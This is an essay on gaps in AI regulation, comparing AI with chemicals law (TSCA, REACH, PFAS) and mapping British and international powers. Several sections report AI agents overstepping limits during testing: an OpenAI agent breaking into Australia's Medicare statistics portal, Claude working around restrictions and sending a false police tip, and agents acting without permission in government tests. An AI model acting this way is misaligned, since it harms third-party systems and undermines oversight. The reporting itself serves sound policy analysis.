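For AI, it matters whether a residual authority is excluded whenever another regulator *could* act or only when one *does*. The FCA can act against a bank that uses a faulty model. If that were enough to exclude the residual authority, no regulator would deal with the model's developer. A narrower clause would exclude the authority only where another regulator could require the same company to make the same correction.

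### How courts read broad powers

Courts can narrow even a well-drafted power. In 1931 the US Supreme Court decided that the FTC couldn't stop misleading advertisements for an "obesity cure" without showing harm to competitors. Congress added the ban on unfair and deceptive practices in 1938. In 2018 a federal appeals court threw out an FTC order requiring LabMD, a medical laboratory, to adopt a reasonable data security programme, because the order was too vague to enforce. In 2021 the Supreme Court ended the FTC's usual method of recovering money for consumers, which was to go directly to federal court.

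An order to make an AI model "reasonably safe" might fail for the same reason as the order in LabMD. A regulator would need to know enough about the model to order a specific correction, such as blocking a particular feature or retesting the model on long documents. A residual authority would therefore need access to the model and staff who understood it, as well as a broad statute.

Courts can apply a broad duty more easily when the legislature defines the harm and leaves only the cause open. The general duty clause in American workplace safety law is limited to death and serious physical harm, which made it easier to apply to the danger killer whales posed to their trainers. The same wording would also cover a model that helped someone make a weapon, if the duty applied to developers.

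## Do existing powers leave real gaps?

In 1975 opponents of an American chemicals law argued that regulators could already ban any chemical they thought they should. Supporters of sector regulation now make a similar argument about AI. The older claim is easier to judge, because White House officials recorded both sides and returned to the argument a year later.

### The chemicals dispute of 1971–76

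The Council on Environmental Quality's 1971 report recommended a national law on toxic substances, and President Nixon's administration proposed one that February. The House and Senate passed conflicting versions in 1972 and 1973 but failed both times to agree on a common text.

In November 1975, a House committee was about to finish work on a new bill. James Lynn, President Gerald Ford's budget director, and James Connor, the aide who collected other advisers' comments, asked Ford whether he still wanted a law (Connor and Lynn, 1975, *Toxic Substances Legislation*).

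Lynn's memo included a table of the laws that already applied to chemicals. During production, the Occupational Safety and Health Act protected workers, while the Clean Air Act and the Water Pollution Control Act limited what factories released. During marketing and use, one law covered food, drugs and cosmetics, another covered pesticides, and a third covered consumer products. Lynn counted disposal as part of a chemical's life, but his table had no entry for it.

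These laws left out the testing of ordinary industrial chemicals before sale and some of the ways chemicals escaped into the environment. For example, coolant leaked from discarded refrigerators and air conditioners, and ink washed from discarded cardboard boxes into streams.

Lynn also recorded the case against a new law. Regulators knew of no substance then in use that they thought should be banned but couldn't ban under existing law, so it would be prudent to wait until they found one. The EPA could study any chemical, even one it had no power to regulate, and publishing the results might be enough to change producers' behavior. A new law would also probably miss many of the hazards that existing laws missed. For example, the fluorocarbons in aerosol cans had seemed harmless until scientists began to suspect that they damaged the ozone layer.

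The two sides also disagreed about cost. The EPA expected the law to cost industry $80 million to $140 million a year, less than 0.2 percent of its sales. Dow Chemical estimated $2 billion, or nearly 3 percent.

Lynn gave Ford four options:

| Option | What it would do | An argument for it | An argument against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oppose any new law | Leave chemicals to the existing laws | Gives time to find out exactly which powers are missing | Leaves some chemicals uncontrolled |
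| Fill only the known gaps | Control fluorocarbons and PCBs from aerosols, refrigerators and cardboard | Doesn't duplicate existing powers | Provides no information about the next dangerous chemical |
| Support John McCollister's bill | Make the EPA list suspect chemicals and review only those | Companies know what the law covers | The EPA and other agencies would object strongly |
| Keep supporting the stricter Tunney and Eckhardt bills, with changes | Review every new chemical and every new use | Gives the government much more information | Puts the heaviest burden on industry, perhaps for no better results |

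President Ford favored the McCollister bill, although one adviser had correctly warned him that Congress would not act on it. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 required companies to notify the EPA of new chemicals, with some exemptions, and not just those on a list.

### Who was right about PCBs

Polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs) are oily chemicals that manufacturers used in electrical equipment and some copying paper. Some of that paper ended up in recycled cardboard. Under Lynn's second option, PCBs already counted as inadequately covered, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that regulators could ban whatever they wanted.

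The final bill reached Ford in October 1976. In *S. 3149*, Cannon (1976) recommended that he sign it and attached a memo from the acting budget director, Paul O'Neill. O'Neill wrote that there was still no effective way to regulate PCBs until they had spread far enough to affect the water supply. By then, the legal duty might fall on a water supplier that had never made or used them. The supporters of a new law were right that this power was misplaced. The act banned the manufacture and sale of PCBs within two and a half years, with some exemptions.

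But the sceptics also had a point. O'Neill conceded that the original reason for proposing a law, the lack of effective control over many toxic substances, no longer existed. Since 1971 Congress had passed or strengthened laws on pesticides, consumer products, drinking water, water pollution and solid waste. A law written to fill the gaps of 1971 would have duplicated much of what those laws covered.

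They were partly right about fluorocarbons too. In EPA's *Quarles Testifies on the Need for Toxic Substances Act* (1975), John Quarles, the agency's deputy head, accepted that scientists probably couldn't have predicted the danger when fluorocarbons first went on sale. So requiring companies to test the chemicals before selling them might have achieved nothing. But a power to regulate discarded refrigerators would still have been useful once scientists suspected a problem.

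The sceptics' claim depended too much on what regulators already believed. Quarles's main example was vinyl chloride, a chemical used to make plastics, which had caused a rare liver cancer and killed at least 15 Americans. OSHA had power over the factories, but it tightened the exposure limit only in 1974, after the first deaths became public. Regulators who can't require tests will know of few chemicals they ought to ban, so a short list of bans they wanted but couldn't impose doesn't prove that their powers are adequate.

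### From training to harm

Lynn's table can be adapted to a general-purpose model. This version is for Britain.

| Stage | Who has power in Britain | What they can't do | Form of gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | The Information Commissioner, over personal data | Limit the dangerous abilities that a model acquires | Missing |
| Testing by the developer | The police, if someone deliberately breaks into a computer | Require safe test conditions in advance | Missing |
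| Release | No regulator, though the AI Security Institute tests models by agreement | Delay or stop a release | Missing |
| Building a product | The regulator for that product, if there is one | Make the developer disclose known faults | Misplaced |
| Use by a bank or hospital | The regulator for that sector | Make the developer correct the model | Misplaced |
| Use by a private person | The police after a crime, and Ofcom for some online services | Deal with advice that is harmful but legal | Partly missing |
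| A complaint about a decision | The courts and regulators of equality and data protection | Help people who don't know that AI was involved | Unused |
| A fault that appears in several sectors | Each regulator, in its own field | Require reports from all the sectors affected | Missing |

Existing law is strongest in the middle of this table, where firms build and use products, as the law on chemicals was in 1975. Most of the missing powers are at the two ends. Most of the ten gaps that MPs on the business committee listed in November also concern training, testing and release. The EU has covered much of this by giving its AI Office powers over developers, and the clause that British ministers tabled in October 2026 would let the government require tests.

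A missing power matters only if a situation arises that calls for it. Britain has no power to stop the release of a dangerous model, but that gap does no harm if no dangerous model ever appears. An assessment therefore needs evidence of both the limits of existing powers and the harm that results from those limits.

### The British evidence

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, mapped British regulation in the July 2023 report *Regulating AI in the UK*, shortly after the government proposed its five principles. It found that large parts of the economy had little or no regulation through which to apply them. No regulator comprehensively monitored recruitment and employment, while policing and education had an uneven mixture of regulators. Government departments that paid benefits or looked for tax fraud often had no direct regulator, and neither did much of retail. An employer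 who used a faulty model to reject applicants might break equality law, but no official would routinely check for this.

DSIT conceded in 2024 that regulators who could deal with the deployers of general-purpose models might not always be able to deal with their developers. The Ada Lovelace Institute found that in some fields, nobody supervised the deployers either.

Michael Birtwistle, who co-wrote the report, was still making the argument two years later. In October 2025 he told Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights that Britain regulates AI "only incidentally and not well", according to Computer Weekly. The committee's inquiry collected more than 70 written submissions and held ten hearings with academics, campaigners, technology companies, regulators and the AI minister.

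The Joint Committee on Human Rights published its report on 14 September 2026, with 39 conclusions and 20 recommendations (Rijo, 2026, *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*). The committee called the legal landscape "patchy and confused". It found that many regulators deal with some of the harms from AI, but no single body coordinates their work, and some people who suffer harm can't get redress.

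The committee heard about sexual deepfakes of women and girls, profiling that disproportionately affected Black and minority ethnic prisoners, software that flagged workers for discipline without reasonable cause, and facial recognition in public without consent. Existing law covers much of this. Prisons have duties under equality law, and facial recognition usually involves personal data. If the prison service profiles people unfairly, a new duty on the developer of a general-purpose model may not help, especially if the service built its own simple system.

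These cases are therefore better evidence of unused powers than of missing ones. One reason the powers go unused, according to the committee, is that people often don't know AI has affected a decision about them, so they don't complain, and a regulator that relies on complaints won't hear about it. Regulators may also lack the staff to look for problems themselves. A witness in October 2025 described "significant gaps in regulatory capability and resourcing", according to a transcript published by UK Parliament.

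The committee's other main complaint is that large developers are too free to pass liability on to deployers. Suppose a council buys a fraud detection tool from a developer under a contract that makes the council responsible for every wrong result. If the tool wrongly flags a family for fraud, the family can challenge the council, but the council may not be able to recover anything from the developer. The developer then has less reason to fix the fault, and the council may not know how to fix it.

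A contract can decide which of two parties pays for a mistake, but it can't cancel a legal duty that Parliament puts on a developer. So the complaint about contracts is mostly a complaint that Britain has few such duties. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) similarly says that British laws that could cover AI apply mainly when someone deploys it, and that regulators can't test an AI system before release or block one they consider too dangerous. This overstates the gap for AI in medical devices, because many of those devices need independent certification before sale, but it is broadly right for the models inside them.

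This inquiry can show that the problems extend beyond a single sector, but not how common these harms are, because parliamentary inquiries choose their witnesses and hear mostly from people with strong opinions. The committee wants an AI bill, a new regulator and a duty of due diligence on everyone in the supply chain. The government made no commitments by its deadline to respond, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*.

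### Twenty jurisdictions

Britain might be unusual, so it helps to compare it with other places that use advanced models without making them. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers the EU and 19 countries, including Australia, Brazil, India, Japan, Kenya and Britain. None of the twenty hosts a developer of the most advanced models.

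Five researchers read laws, regulations, official guidance, strategies and bills between 8 June and 30 July 2026. They looked for provisions on assessing large-scale risks, testing models, banning particular uses or abilities, and reporting serious incidents. If a full search found nothing, they recorded that as a result. Outside experts checked the findings for each jurisdiction. The researchers found 382 relevant provisions in 101 documents.

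Only 85 of the 382 measures, or 22 percent, were binding law in force. The EU and Brazil together had more than half of these 85, and ten of the 20 jurisdictions had no binding measures of their own. Britain had 12, all in the Online Safety Act and the Crime and Policing Act. None of the 12 put a duty on the developer of a general-purpose model.

The results for testing were even more lopsided. Of 136 provisions on evaluating or verifying AI, six were binding, and only two of those required the company that built a model to evaluate it. One was in the EU's AI Act and the other in South Korea's. (The summary of the study mentions only the EU, but its detailed count includes South Korea.)

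Schwab and colleagues also analyzed sector-specific rules separately. These contained 97 provisions, of which 25 applied to AI providers. Only four of those 25 dealt with evaluating the general-purpose model itself, and regulators couldn't enforce any of the four. The sector rules they could enforce applied to systems already running inside supervised firms. Power is therefore misplaced across many countries, because regulators can act against a bank but have only non-binding rules for the model itself.

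The study also found that sector rules keep the reporting triggers of the laws they came from. A financial firm may have to report a data breach, a service failure or a suspicious transaction. A model that overestimates irregular earnings would cause none of these, because it would keep running normally while the bank made bad loans. The study found no body anywhere responsible for combining reports about different models and uses to spot a failure common to them all.

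The main weakness of these figures is that they leave out laws that apply to AI without mentioning it. For instance, they exclude the British rule that lenders must check whether borrowers can afford to repay, even though it applies to a bank that uses a model. They also exclude most consumer and data protection law, which can apply to developers as well as deployers. The study can therefore show how little new law governments have written for general-purpose models, but not that existing law fails.

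It also records what documents require rather than what people do. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies there take ministry guidance to mean "obey", so a country without a binding AI law may still put real pressure on firms.

### The Medicare portal

In the early morning of 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending in Australia. It tried to get non-public data from a government health institute and failed. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance system, and retrieved both public and non-public data. This was an internal agent without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages:

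- By 12 August, OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident, after a review of billions of past test and training runs.
- On 10 September, 83 days after the breach, OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency in charge of Medicare, uses for tip-offs from the public.
- On 11 September, almost 36 hours later, the agency's staff noticed the email.
- On 15 September, they confirmed that the portal had a security weakness.
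- It took nine days from the email for the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute to find out.

Several Australian bodies had some power in this area, but none had the power that would have helped. Services Australia could repair its own portal, but it couldn't inspect OpenAI's tests. The privacy regulator deals with personal information, and OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent read patients' records or other personal information. The AI Safety Institute has no enforcement powers. The police can investigate hacking, but hacking laws usually depend on a person's intent, and OpenAI said the breach was unintentional.

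Schwab and colleagues counted 45 relevant provisions in Australia, more than in any other country in their study, but all the binding ones applied only to particular sectors. In a search that ended six weeks before OpenAI sent its email, they found no binding duty outside the EU for developers to report serious incidents.

The Australian government seems to have concluded that existing law wasn't enough. In September it was considering both a police response and new laws (The Straits Times, *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system*, 2026). In November it said it would create an AI safety regulator (ABC News, *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach*, 2026) and planned "significant penalties" (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026). AI companies will have to report hacks, according to Stanciuc's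 *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach* (2026).

Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) quotes a government review that asks ministers only to "consider" compulsory reporting. The review also suggests options for a "failure to prevent" offence. Such laws usually let prosecutors convict a company for lacking adequate precautions, without proving that its managers intended the crime. The government accepted all 18 recommendations but didn't publish the findings behind them, so outsiders can't check which gaps its officials found.

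### Other accidents during testing

In October 2026, Anthropic reported similar problems in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some that belonged to American government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic considered the effects minimal but cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

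In July, according to Fortune, a Claude model sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The police system marked it as spam, and Anthropic took two months to detect and report it. The police called the delay "unacceptable", but they have no authority over how an AI company runs its tests. A law against false reports would probably apply only if a person knew the report was false. California already makes large developers report critical safety incidents, but a tip that hurt nobody would probably not qualify.

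Government testers can have such accidents too. Schwab and colleagues mention 19 events during tests by Britain's AI Security Institute in which agents acted without permission against real systems or people. A new duty that applied only to developers would not cover these.

Sector regulation could have done little in any of these cases. The incidents affected a health portal, a police website and other government services, but they arose from how someone tested a model. No bank, hospital or other regulated deployer had chosen to use that model. Even if a health regulator had told every hospital in Australia to be careful with AI, the agent would still have broken into the health portal.

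None of these accidents is known to have injured anyone, so they are weak evidence that the gap has caused much damage so far. But in 1975 the sceptics advised waiting for a chemical that existing law couldn't control, and AI agents in testing already meet that standard, at least outside the EU. Governments learned of the accidents mainly because the companies looked for them and chose to disclose them.

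### Why nobody may act when several regulators could

In the loan example, by contrast, regulators do have some relevant powers. The FCA supervises the lender, the Information Commissioner deals with personal data, and the equality regulator could take an interest if the errors affected one group more than others. With three possible regulators, it might seem likely that at least one would investigate the model.

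*Recognizing the Regulatory Commons* (2003), by the American law professor William Buzbee, explains why this may not happen. It starts with farmers who share a pasture. Each farmer gets the full benefit of adding a cow but bears only part of the damage to the grass, so together they add too many. Buzbee argues that regulators who share responsibility for a problem are instead tempted to do too little. One of his examples is urban sprawl, which results from decisions by many local, state and federal bodies, none of them clearly in charge.

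Suppose a proper investigation of a faulty model would cost £2 million and prevent £6 million of losses, spread evenly over the fields of six regulators. The investigation is worthwhile for the country. But a regulator that pays for it alone spends £2 million to prevent £1 million of losses in its own field, so each regulator would do better to wait for another to investigate.

Buzbee gives other reasons besides money for regulators' inaction. A regulator that takes on a powerful company risks losing in court and annoying ministers, and if it succeeds, it has to share the credit. If it does nothing, few people will blame it in particular. The public is also confused about whom to complain to. A borrower who got a bad loan and a tenant who lost a flat might write to different bodies, and neither body would feel much pressure.

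The theory explains how a power can go unused even when no one is lazy or incompetent. It also suggests that giving every sector regulator some power over AI developers might work poorly, because each would have even more reason to expect the others to act. Making one body clearly responsible might work better, even with no greater powers, because ministers and the public would know whom to blame.

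Regulators do sometimes act, though. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI together in October 2026. They are mostly elected, and protecting children from a famous company is popular with voters. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country and restored it about a month later, after making changes. The authority acted under a general privacy law that predated ChatGPT and applied directly to the developer.

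Buzbee's theory fits best where a fault is technical, spread thinly across many fields and hard for victims to notice. Overestimated earnings and missed details in long medical records are faults of this kind. A regulator has much more reason to act alone on a scandal involving children.

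## Can a maker assess uses it does not control?

When a fault does a little harm in each of many sectors, each regulator may have too little reason to look for it. Upstream duties require the model's developer to look for it instead. This works only if the developer can find the fault, and judge how much it matters, without controlling who uses the model or how.

Chemical companies have faced a similar task for years. They begin by separating hazard, the harm a substance can cause, from exposure, the amount that reaches people. Risk depends on both. The acid in a car battery can burn skin, but it poses little risk to a driver who never opens the battery. A maker can measure hazards in its laboratory. To address exposure, it has to ask customers how they use the product, make estimates, or tell customers how to use the product safely.

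### How REACH works

In the EU, a company that makes or imports at least a tonne of a substance a year usually has to register it with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) before selling it. The company submits a dossier on the substance's properties and uses, and larger amounts require more data:

| Amount per company per year | Main additions to the dossier |
|---|---|
| 1 to 10 tonnes | Basic tests, such as skin irritation and harm to water fleas |
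| 10 to 100 tonnes | A 28-day study in animals and a chemical safety report |
| 100 to 1,000 tonnes | A 90-day study in animals and tests for harm to unborn young |
| 1,000 tonnes or more | Further studies of reproduction, and sometimes of cancer |

Tonnage is a crude guide to exposure, since ten tonnes of solvent in sealed machines may reach fewer people than one tonne in household sprays. But companies know how much they sell, and inspectors can check the amount.

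The chemical safety report is where the maker deals with other people's uses. If the substance is hazardous, the maker works through each use it is willing to support:

1. It sets a "derived no-effect level", the exposure below which it expects no harm. It usually starts from a dose that did not harm laboratory animals and divides this by safety factors, because people may be more sensitive than rats.
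2. It writes an exposure scenario, which describes the conditions for safe use, such as the length of a task, the ventilation and the type of gloves.
3. It estimates how much of the substance would reach people under those conditions.
4. It divides that estimate by the no-effect level. If the result is below 1, the risk counts as controlled. Otherwise the maker tightens the conditions and calculates again, or decides not to support the use.

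The maker then attaches the exposure scenarios to the safety data sheet, a standard document that suppliers give to business customers.

### One solvent with three uses

Suppose a company makes 500 tonnes a year of a solvent. It sets the no-effect level for workers at 100 milligrams per cubic metre of air, averaged over a working day, and considers three uses:

| Use | Exposure without precautions (mg/m³) | Precaution | Exposure with it (mg/m³) | Risk ratio |
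|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degreasing metal parts in a sealed machine | 20 | None needed | 20 | 0.2 |
| Gluing foam in a furniture factory | 400 | An extraction hood that removes 90 percent of the vapour | 40 | 0.4 |
| Cleaning the inside of storage tanks | 2,000 | A portable fan that removes 80 percent | 400 | 4 |

The maker writes scenarios for the first two uses and advises customers against the third. The engineering firm with the sealed machine already meets its conditions. The furniture factory has 12 months to install the hood or find another way to comply.

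The tank-cleaning firm can describe its work to the maker and ask for a scenario that covers it. It can also look for a supplier that already has one, switch to another product, or write its own chemical safety report. The firm knows that its cleaners wear hoods supplied with fresh air from outside the tank, which the maker overlooked. The hoods reduce the solvent the cleaners breathe to a fortieth, or 50 milligrams per cubic metre, and the ratio to 0.5. The firm can put this calculation in its own report, and must notify ECHA that it is using the solvent outside the supplier's conditions.

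REACH therefore requires the maker to state which conditions of use it has checked, rather than to foresee every use. Customers who work outside those conditions must assess the risk themselves. Customers must also tell their supplier if they learn of a new hazard or find that the recommended precautions don't work.

### What officials found when they checked

Before REACH, European law exempted more than 100,000 older substances from the tests it required for new ones. By the last main registration deadline, in 2018, companies had registered about 21,500 substances.

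Many of the dossiers were poor. In 2018 ECHA completed 286 compliance checks and found important safety information missing in 211 cases, or 74 percent. ECHA targets its checks at substances that may be dangerous and dossiers that look weak, so the rate for all dossiers was probably lower. German government scientists, who screened high-volume substances more widely, found that about a third of the dossiers failed to meet the requirements.

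ECHA mainly checks that a dossier is complete, not that the science is sound. A company could therefore give a weak excuse for skipping an expensive test and sell the substance for years before anyone objected. The missing information was often a test result that the maker could have paid for, so these failures are better evidence about companies' diligence than about their ability to foresee uses.

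The European Commission first reviewed REACH in 2013 and found no need for major changes. In its second review, in 2018, it still considered the law effective but set out 16 actions, including improving the dossiers and making safety data sheets easier to use. With scenarios attached, a sheet can run to hundreds of pages, and a small workshop may struggle to find the few lines that apply to it. The EU later raised the share of dossiers that ECHA must check from 5 to 20 percent.

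Imports are another weakness. *REACH Regulation* (2026), a Council of the European Union background note for environment ministers, reports that inspectors in 29 countries carried out 2,603 checks for ECHA's latest enforcement project and found that one in three substances in imported mixtures lacked the required registration. *Europe's "REACH" for Leadership in Global Governance* (Pasquier, 2022) attributes the law's worldwide influence partly to the EU's power to keep unregistered products out of a large market, but the inspections show that unregistered substances still get in. The Council's note adds that growing online sales, with parcels sent straight to consumers, make it harder to carry out enough good inspections.

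The Commission promised in 2020 to revise REACH and fix several of these problems. It produced a first version in September 2025, but its own Regulatory Scrutiny Board rejected it, according to the National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026). On 27 April 2026 the environment commissioner, Jessika Roswall, told the European Parliament that the Commission would not propose a revision, because companies needed legal certainty. The Commission will instead change technical details through committees of national officials and try to improve enforcement.

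The German chemical industry association welcomed the decision, according to SCI's *EU REACH regulation*. The Food Packaging Forum's *REACH reform suspended* reports that campaigners blamed lobbying, and that one group counted 93 Commission meetings with industry and 14 with civil society. The existing law remains in use. The Commission has adopted 11 restrictions on hazardous substances since 2022, according to the EU Chemicals Platform's *European Commission unveils revised REACH restrictions roadmap, showcasing progress and new entries* (2026).

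### A chemical as a whole, or each of its uses

REACH makes the company show that its product can be used safely. Under America's TSCA, EPA has to show that a chemical already on the market presents an unreasonable risk under its conditions of use. The agency has gone back and forth on whether this calls for one finding about the chemical or a separate finding for each use:

- In 2017, under President Trump, EPA adopted a rule based on separate findings. In 2020 it found that methylene chloride posed an unreasonable risk to health in 47 of 53 uses and no such risk in the other six, according to Bergeson (2026), in *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners’ Petition for Review*.
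- In May 2024, under President Biden, EPA's *Procedures for Chemical Risk Evaluation Under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)* (2024) replaced separate findings with one for the whole chemical. EPA also decided that it could not leave any use out, although it could study minor uses in less depth, as JD Supra's *EPA Amends Procedural Framework Rule* explains.
- In September 2025, under Trump again, EPA proposed a return to separate findings. The new rule would also let it leave out uses and exposures that are unlikely to pose an unreasonable risk, according to Hatcher, Lee and Kendrick (2026), in *Toxic Substances Control Act in Transition*. EPA planned to finish the rule in April 2026, then put it back to July.

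Under separate findings for the solvent, EPA would leave the sealed machine alone and write a rule for tank cleaning. Under a single finding, EPA would conclude from the danger in the tanks that the solvent as a whole presents an unreasonable risk. Every use would then have to go to the next stage, including uses that EPA had found safe, according to *EPA’s Proposed Course Corrections to TSCA Risk Evaluation Procedures*, a law firm's summary of the 2025 proposal. Manufacturers also prefer separate findings because a federal finding that a use is safe can stop states from restricting it.

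A single finding makes more sense when people are exposed to the chemical in several places. Suppose a worker at the furniture factory, with a risk ratio of 0.4, also strips old chairs at home, where the ratio is 0.7. Each use passes on its own, but the combined ratio of 1.1 does not. An agency that assesses one use at a time can easily miss this. White House advisers saw the same weakness in American pollution law in 1971.

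In September 2026 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that EPA must judge each condition of use separately and may restrict it only as far as necessary, according to *Methylene Chloride Ruling Limits EPA Rule* (Jones, 2026). The court cancelled the whole of EPA's 2024 rule on methylene chloride, which had banned 40 of the 53 uses and put strict controls on the other 13, and sent the matter back to the agency. EPA had already told the judges that it would no longer defend two of the positions behind the rule, as Bloomberg Law's *EPA Reverses Stance in Defense of Ban on Most Uses of Solvent* (2025) reports.

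The court also rejected EPA's assumption, used in estimating the danger, that workers don't wear protective equipment. EPA's rule set an eight-hour limit of 2 parts per million, where OSHA allows 25. Bergeson (2026) explains in *The East Fork Decision* that TSCA requires "substantial evidence", a stricter standard than applies to most federal rules. Under REACH, makers assume nearly the opposite about workplaces, because their calculations rely on customers following the safety data sheet. Either assumption can be wrong, since workers in one factory may always wear masks while those in the next never do, so someone has to check on site.

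Hitchcock (2026), writing for a campaign group in *Court's methylene chloride decision leaves public health in danger*, complains that the court sent EPA "back to the drawing board after 12 years of work". Courts can also fault the agency for doing too little. According to Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026), the Ninth Circuit sent a rule on the flame retardant decaBDE back to EPA in May 2026 because the agency lacked the evidence to justify leaving out waste disposal and some other routes of exposure.

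The Ninth Circuit was applying a special part of TSCA for chemicals that persist in the environment, so the two decisions don't conflict. Other courts may still read the main law differently from the Fifth Circuit. For now, EPA reports its findings by use. Its May evaluation of another solvent found unreasonable risk in 15 uses that expose workers, according to the National Law Review's *EPA Releases Final Risk Evaluation for 1,2-Dichloroethane* (2026).

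### PFAS and the close substitute

Regulators can judge every use of a chemical correctly and still fail if the maker switches to a closely related one. The best-known example is PFAS, a family of thousands of synthetic chemicals that repel water and oil. Manufacturers use them in firefighting foam, textiles and medical devices. Most hardly break down in nature.

Regulators began with the two PFAS that scientists had studied most, PFOS and PFOA. 3M, a major maker of PFOS, announced in 2000 that it would stop producing the chemical by the end of 2002. Eight American manufacturers later agreed with EPA to phase out PFOA by the end of 2015. The industry replaced both chemicals with many others, often PFAS with shorter carbon chains. Dosunmu, Whiting and colleagues (2025) report in *The unintentional role of chemical regulation in regrettable substitution* that the substitutes tend to be less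 toxic and to build up less in the body. But many last and spread in the environment much as the old chemicals did, and products often need larger amounts of them to work equally well.

The EU first restricted PFOS in 2006 and then studied other PFAS one at a time. Studying 10,000 substances at ten a year would take a thousand years. In 2023 five European countries proposed restricting about 10,000 PFAS together, so that makers couldn't avoid the rules by slightly changing a molecule. A rule for a whole family also covers uses that society may want to keep, such as medical devices, and a revised proposal in August 2025 included the option of letting some uses continue under controls. The final restriction could still come by the end of 2026. The US still mostly regulates PFAS individually. In August 2026 a federal court upheld EPA's listing of PFOA and PFOS as hazardous substances under the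 law on contaminated sites, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA Rule*.

PFAS makers also had information about a hazard and didn't pass it on. Dosunmu and colleagues recount that industry data pointed to possible risks as early as the 1960s, but 3M didn't notify EPA about PFOS in human blood until 1998. TSCA already required companies to report substantial risks. DuPont paid a fine of $10.25 million for failing to report information between 1981 and 2001, and 3M paid $1.5 million without admitting a violation. A law on AI developers could fail in the same way if officials couldn't find out what the developers knew.

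An order against one named AI model would have the same weakness as a ban on one PFAS. The developer could release a similar model under another name, or another company could adapt a copy. A rule covering any model with a certain ability would be harder to avoid, provided someone can measure that ability.

### Abilities that a laboratory can measure

Testers can measure some dangerous abilities without knowing who the customers will be, just as they can measure the hazards of a chemical. Hacking is the clearest case. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported on two OpenAI models in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. A cyber range is a simulated computer network for practising attacks, and this one imitated a well-protected company, with no weaknesses planted by the testers. Both models took over the network in every completed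 run without human help, at a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded.

A real attack would be harder, because nobody was defending the network, the models' usual safeguards were off, and a setup error had given the models extra access at the start. The institute didn't test the models against a bank, a hospital or a water company, but the result matters to all three.

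A developer can also reduce such an ability before release. The Chinese company Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro, as The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent, and Moonshot didn't need to know anything about its customers to do it. The previous model had scored 33 percent, so the removal cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement.

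These tests lack a no-effect level. A chemical company can divide an exposure by the no-effect level and see whether the result is below 1, but nobody has worked out how much hacking ability is safe to release. OpenAI gave both its models a "Critical" rating for cyber risk, and the institute said its results supported the rating. But OpenAI designed the rating scheme itself, and the scheme sets no legal limit.

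### Medical advice and other risks that depend on use

A developer can measure its model's error rate in its own tests, but the number of people harmed also depends on who checks the answers and what patients type. Suppose the tests show that the model, given a description of symptoms, fails to recognise 2 percent of medical emergencies, or 200 in 10,000. If a hospital has nurses who read every answer and catch nine mistakes in ten, 20 patients would still go without urgent care. If people ask the model at home, with no nurse to check the answers, all 200 might go without it. They may also leave out an important symptom, in which case the model would miss more than 2 percent of emergencies.

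The developer could still write something like an exposure scenario. For sorting patients' messages, the conditions might be that the messages are in English and under 500 words, and that a nurse reads each one before anyone acts on the model's answer. A hospital could compare these conditions with its own practice. To use the model for Polish messages, it would have to test that use itself or ask the developer to.

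The EU's AI Act already makes developers pass on a model's intended tasks and limits. But it has no general counterpart to the duty on the tank-cleaning firm. If a business puts a model to a use that the developer hasn't covered and that isn't on the Act's high-risk list, it usually doesn't have to assess the risk or notify a regulator. Adding such a duty would be a fairly cheap way to make the developer's information more useful, although it would burden small firms that use a model for many minor tasks.

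A developer can check whether its model overlooks details in long documents without knowing that a hospital will use it on patients' records. It is less likely to think of testing the model's income estimates for people with irregular earnings, because that requires some knowledge of lending, so a bank will probably find errors in them first. Under REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, customers must report such discoveries to the supplier. For AI models, whether customers must do so depends mostly on their contracts.

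The American dispute is even harder to settle for AI models. The EPA could list 53 uses of methylene chloride, but nobody could list every use of a general-purpose model, so a regulator that needed a separate finding for each use would never finish. A single finding for the whole model would have the problem that Wang and colleagues raise against broad AI laws, because a model's bad medical advice could lead to restrictions on using it to write children's stories. The sensible approach is to judge the whole model for abilities that are dangerous whoever the customer is, such as hacking, and to judge uses such as medical advice and lending separately.

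### How a model differs from a molecule

Benzene is the same molecule today as it was a century ago, so a good study of its toxicity stays useful for decades. Developers replace models within months, and results for one version may not apply to the next. For example, a regulator who relied on the UK institute's results for GPT-5.6 Sol would have badly underestimated GPT-6 Astra. But some tests of models are quick and cheap. A cancer study in rats takes about two years and can cost a million euros, while an attack on the institute's network cost $168 once the testers had built it. It is realistic to repeat that test for each new version, but a study of how patients follow medical advice would take much longer to repeat.

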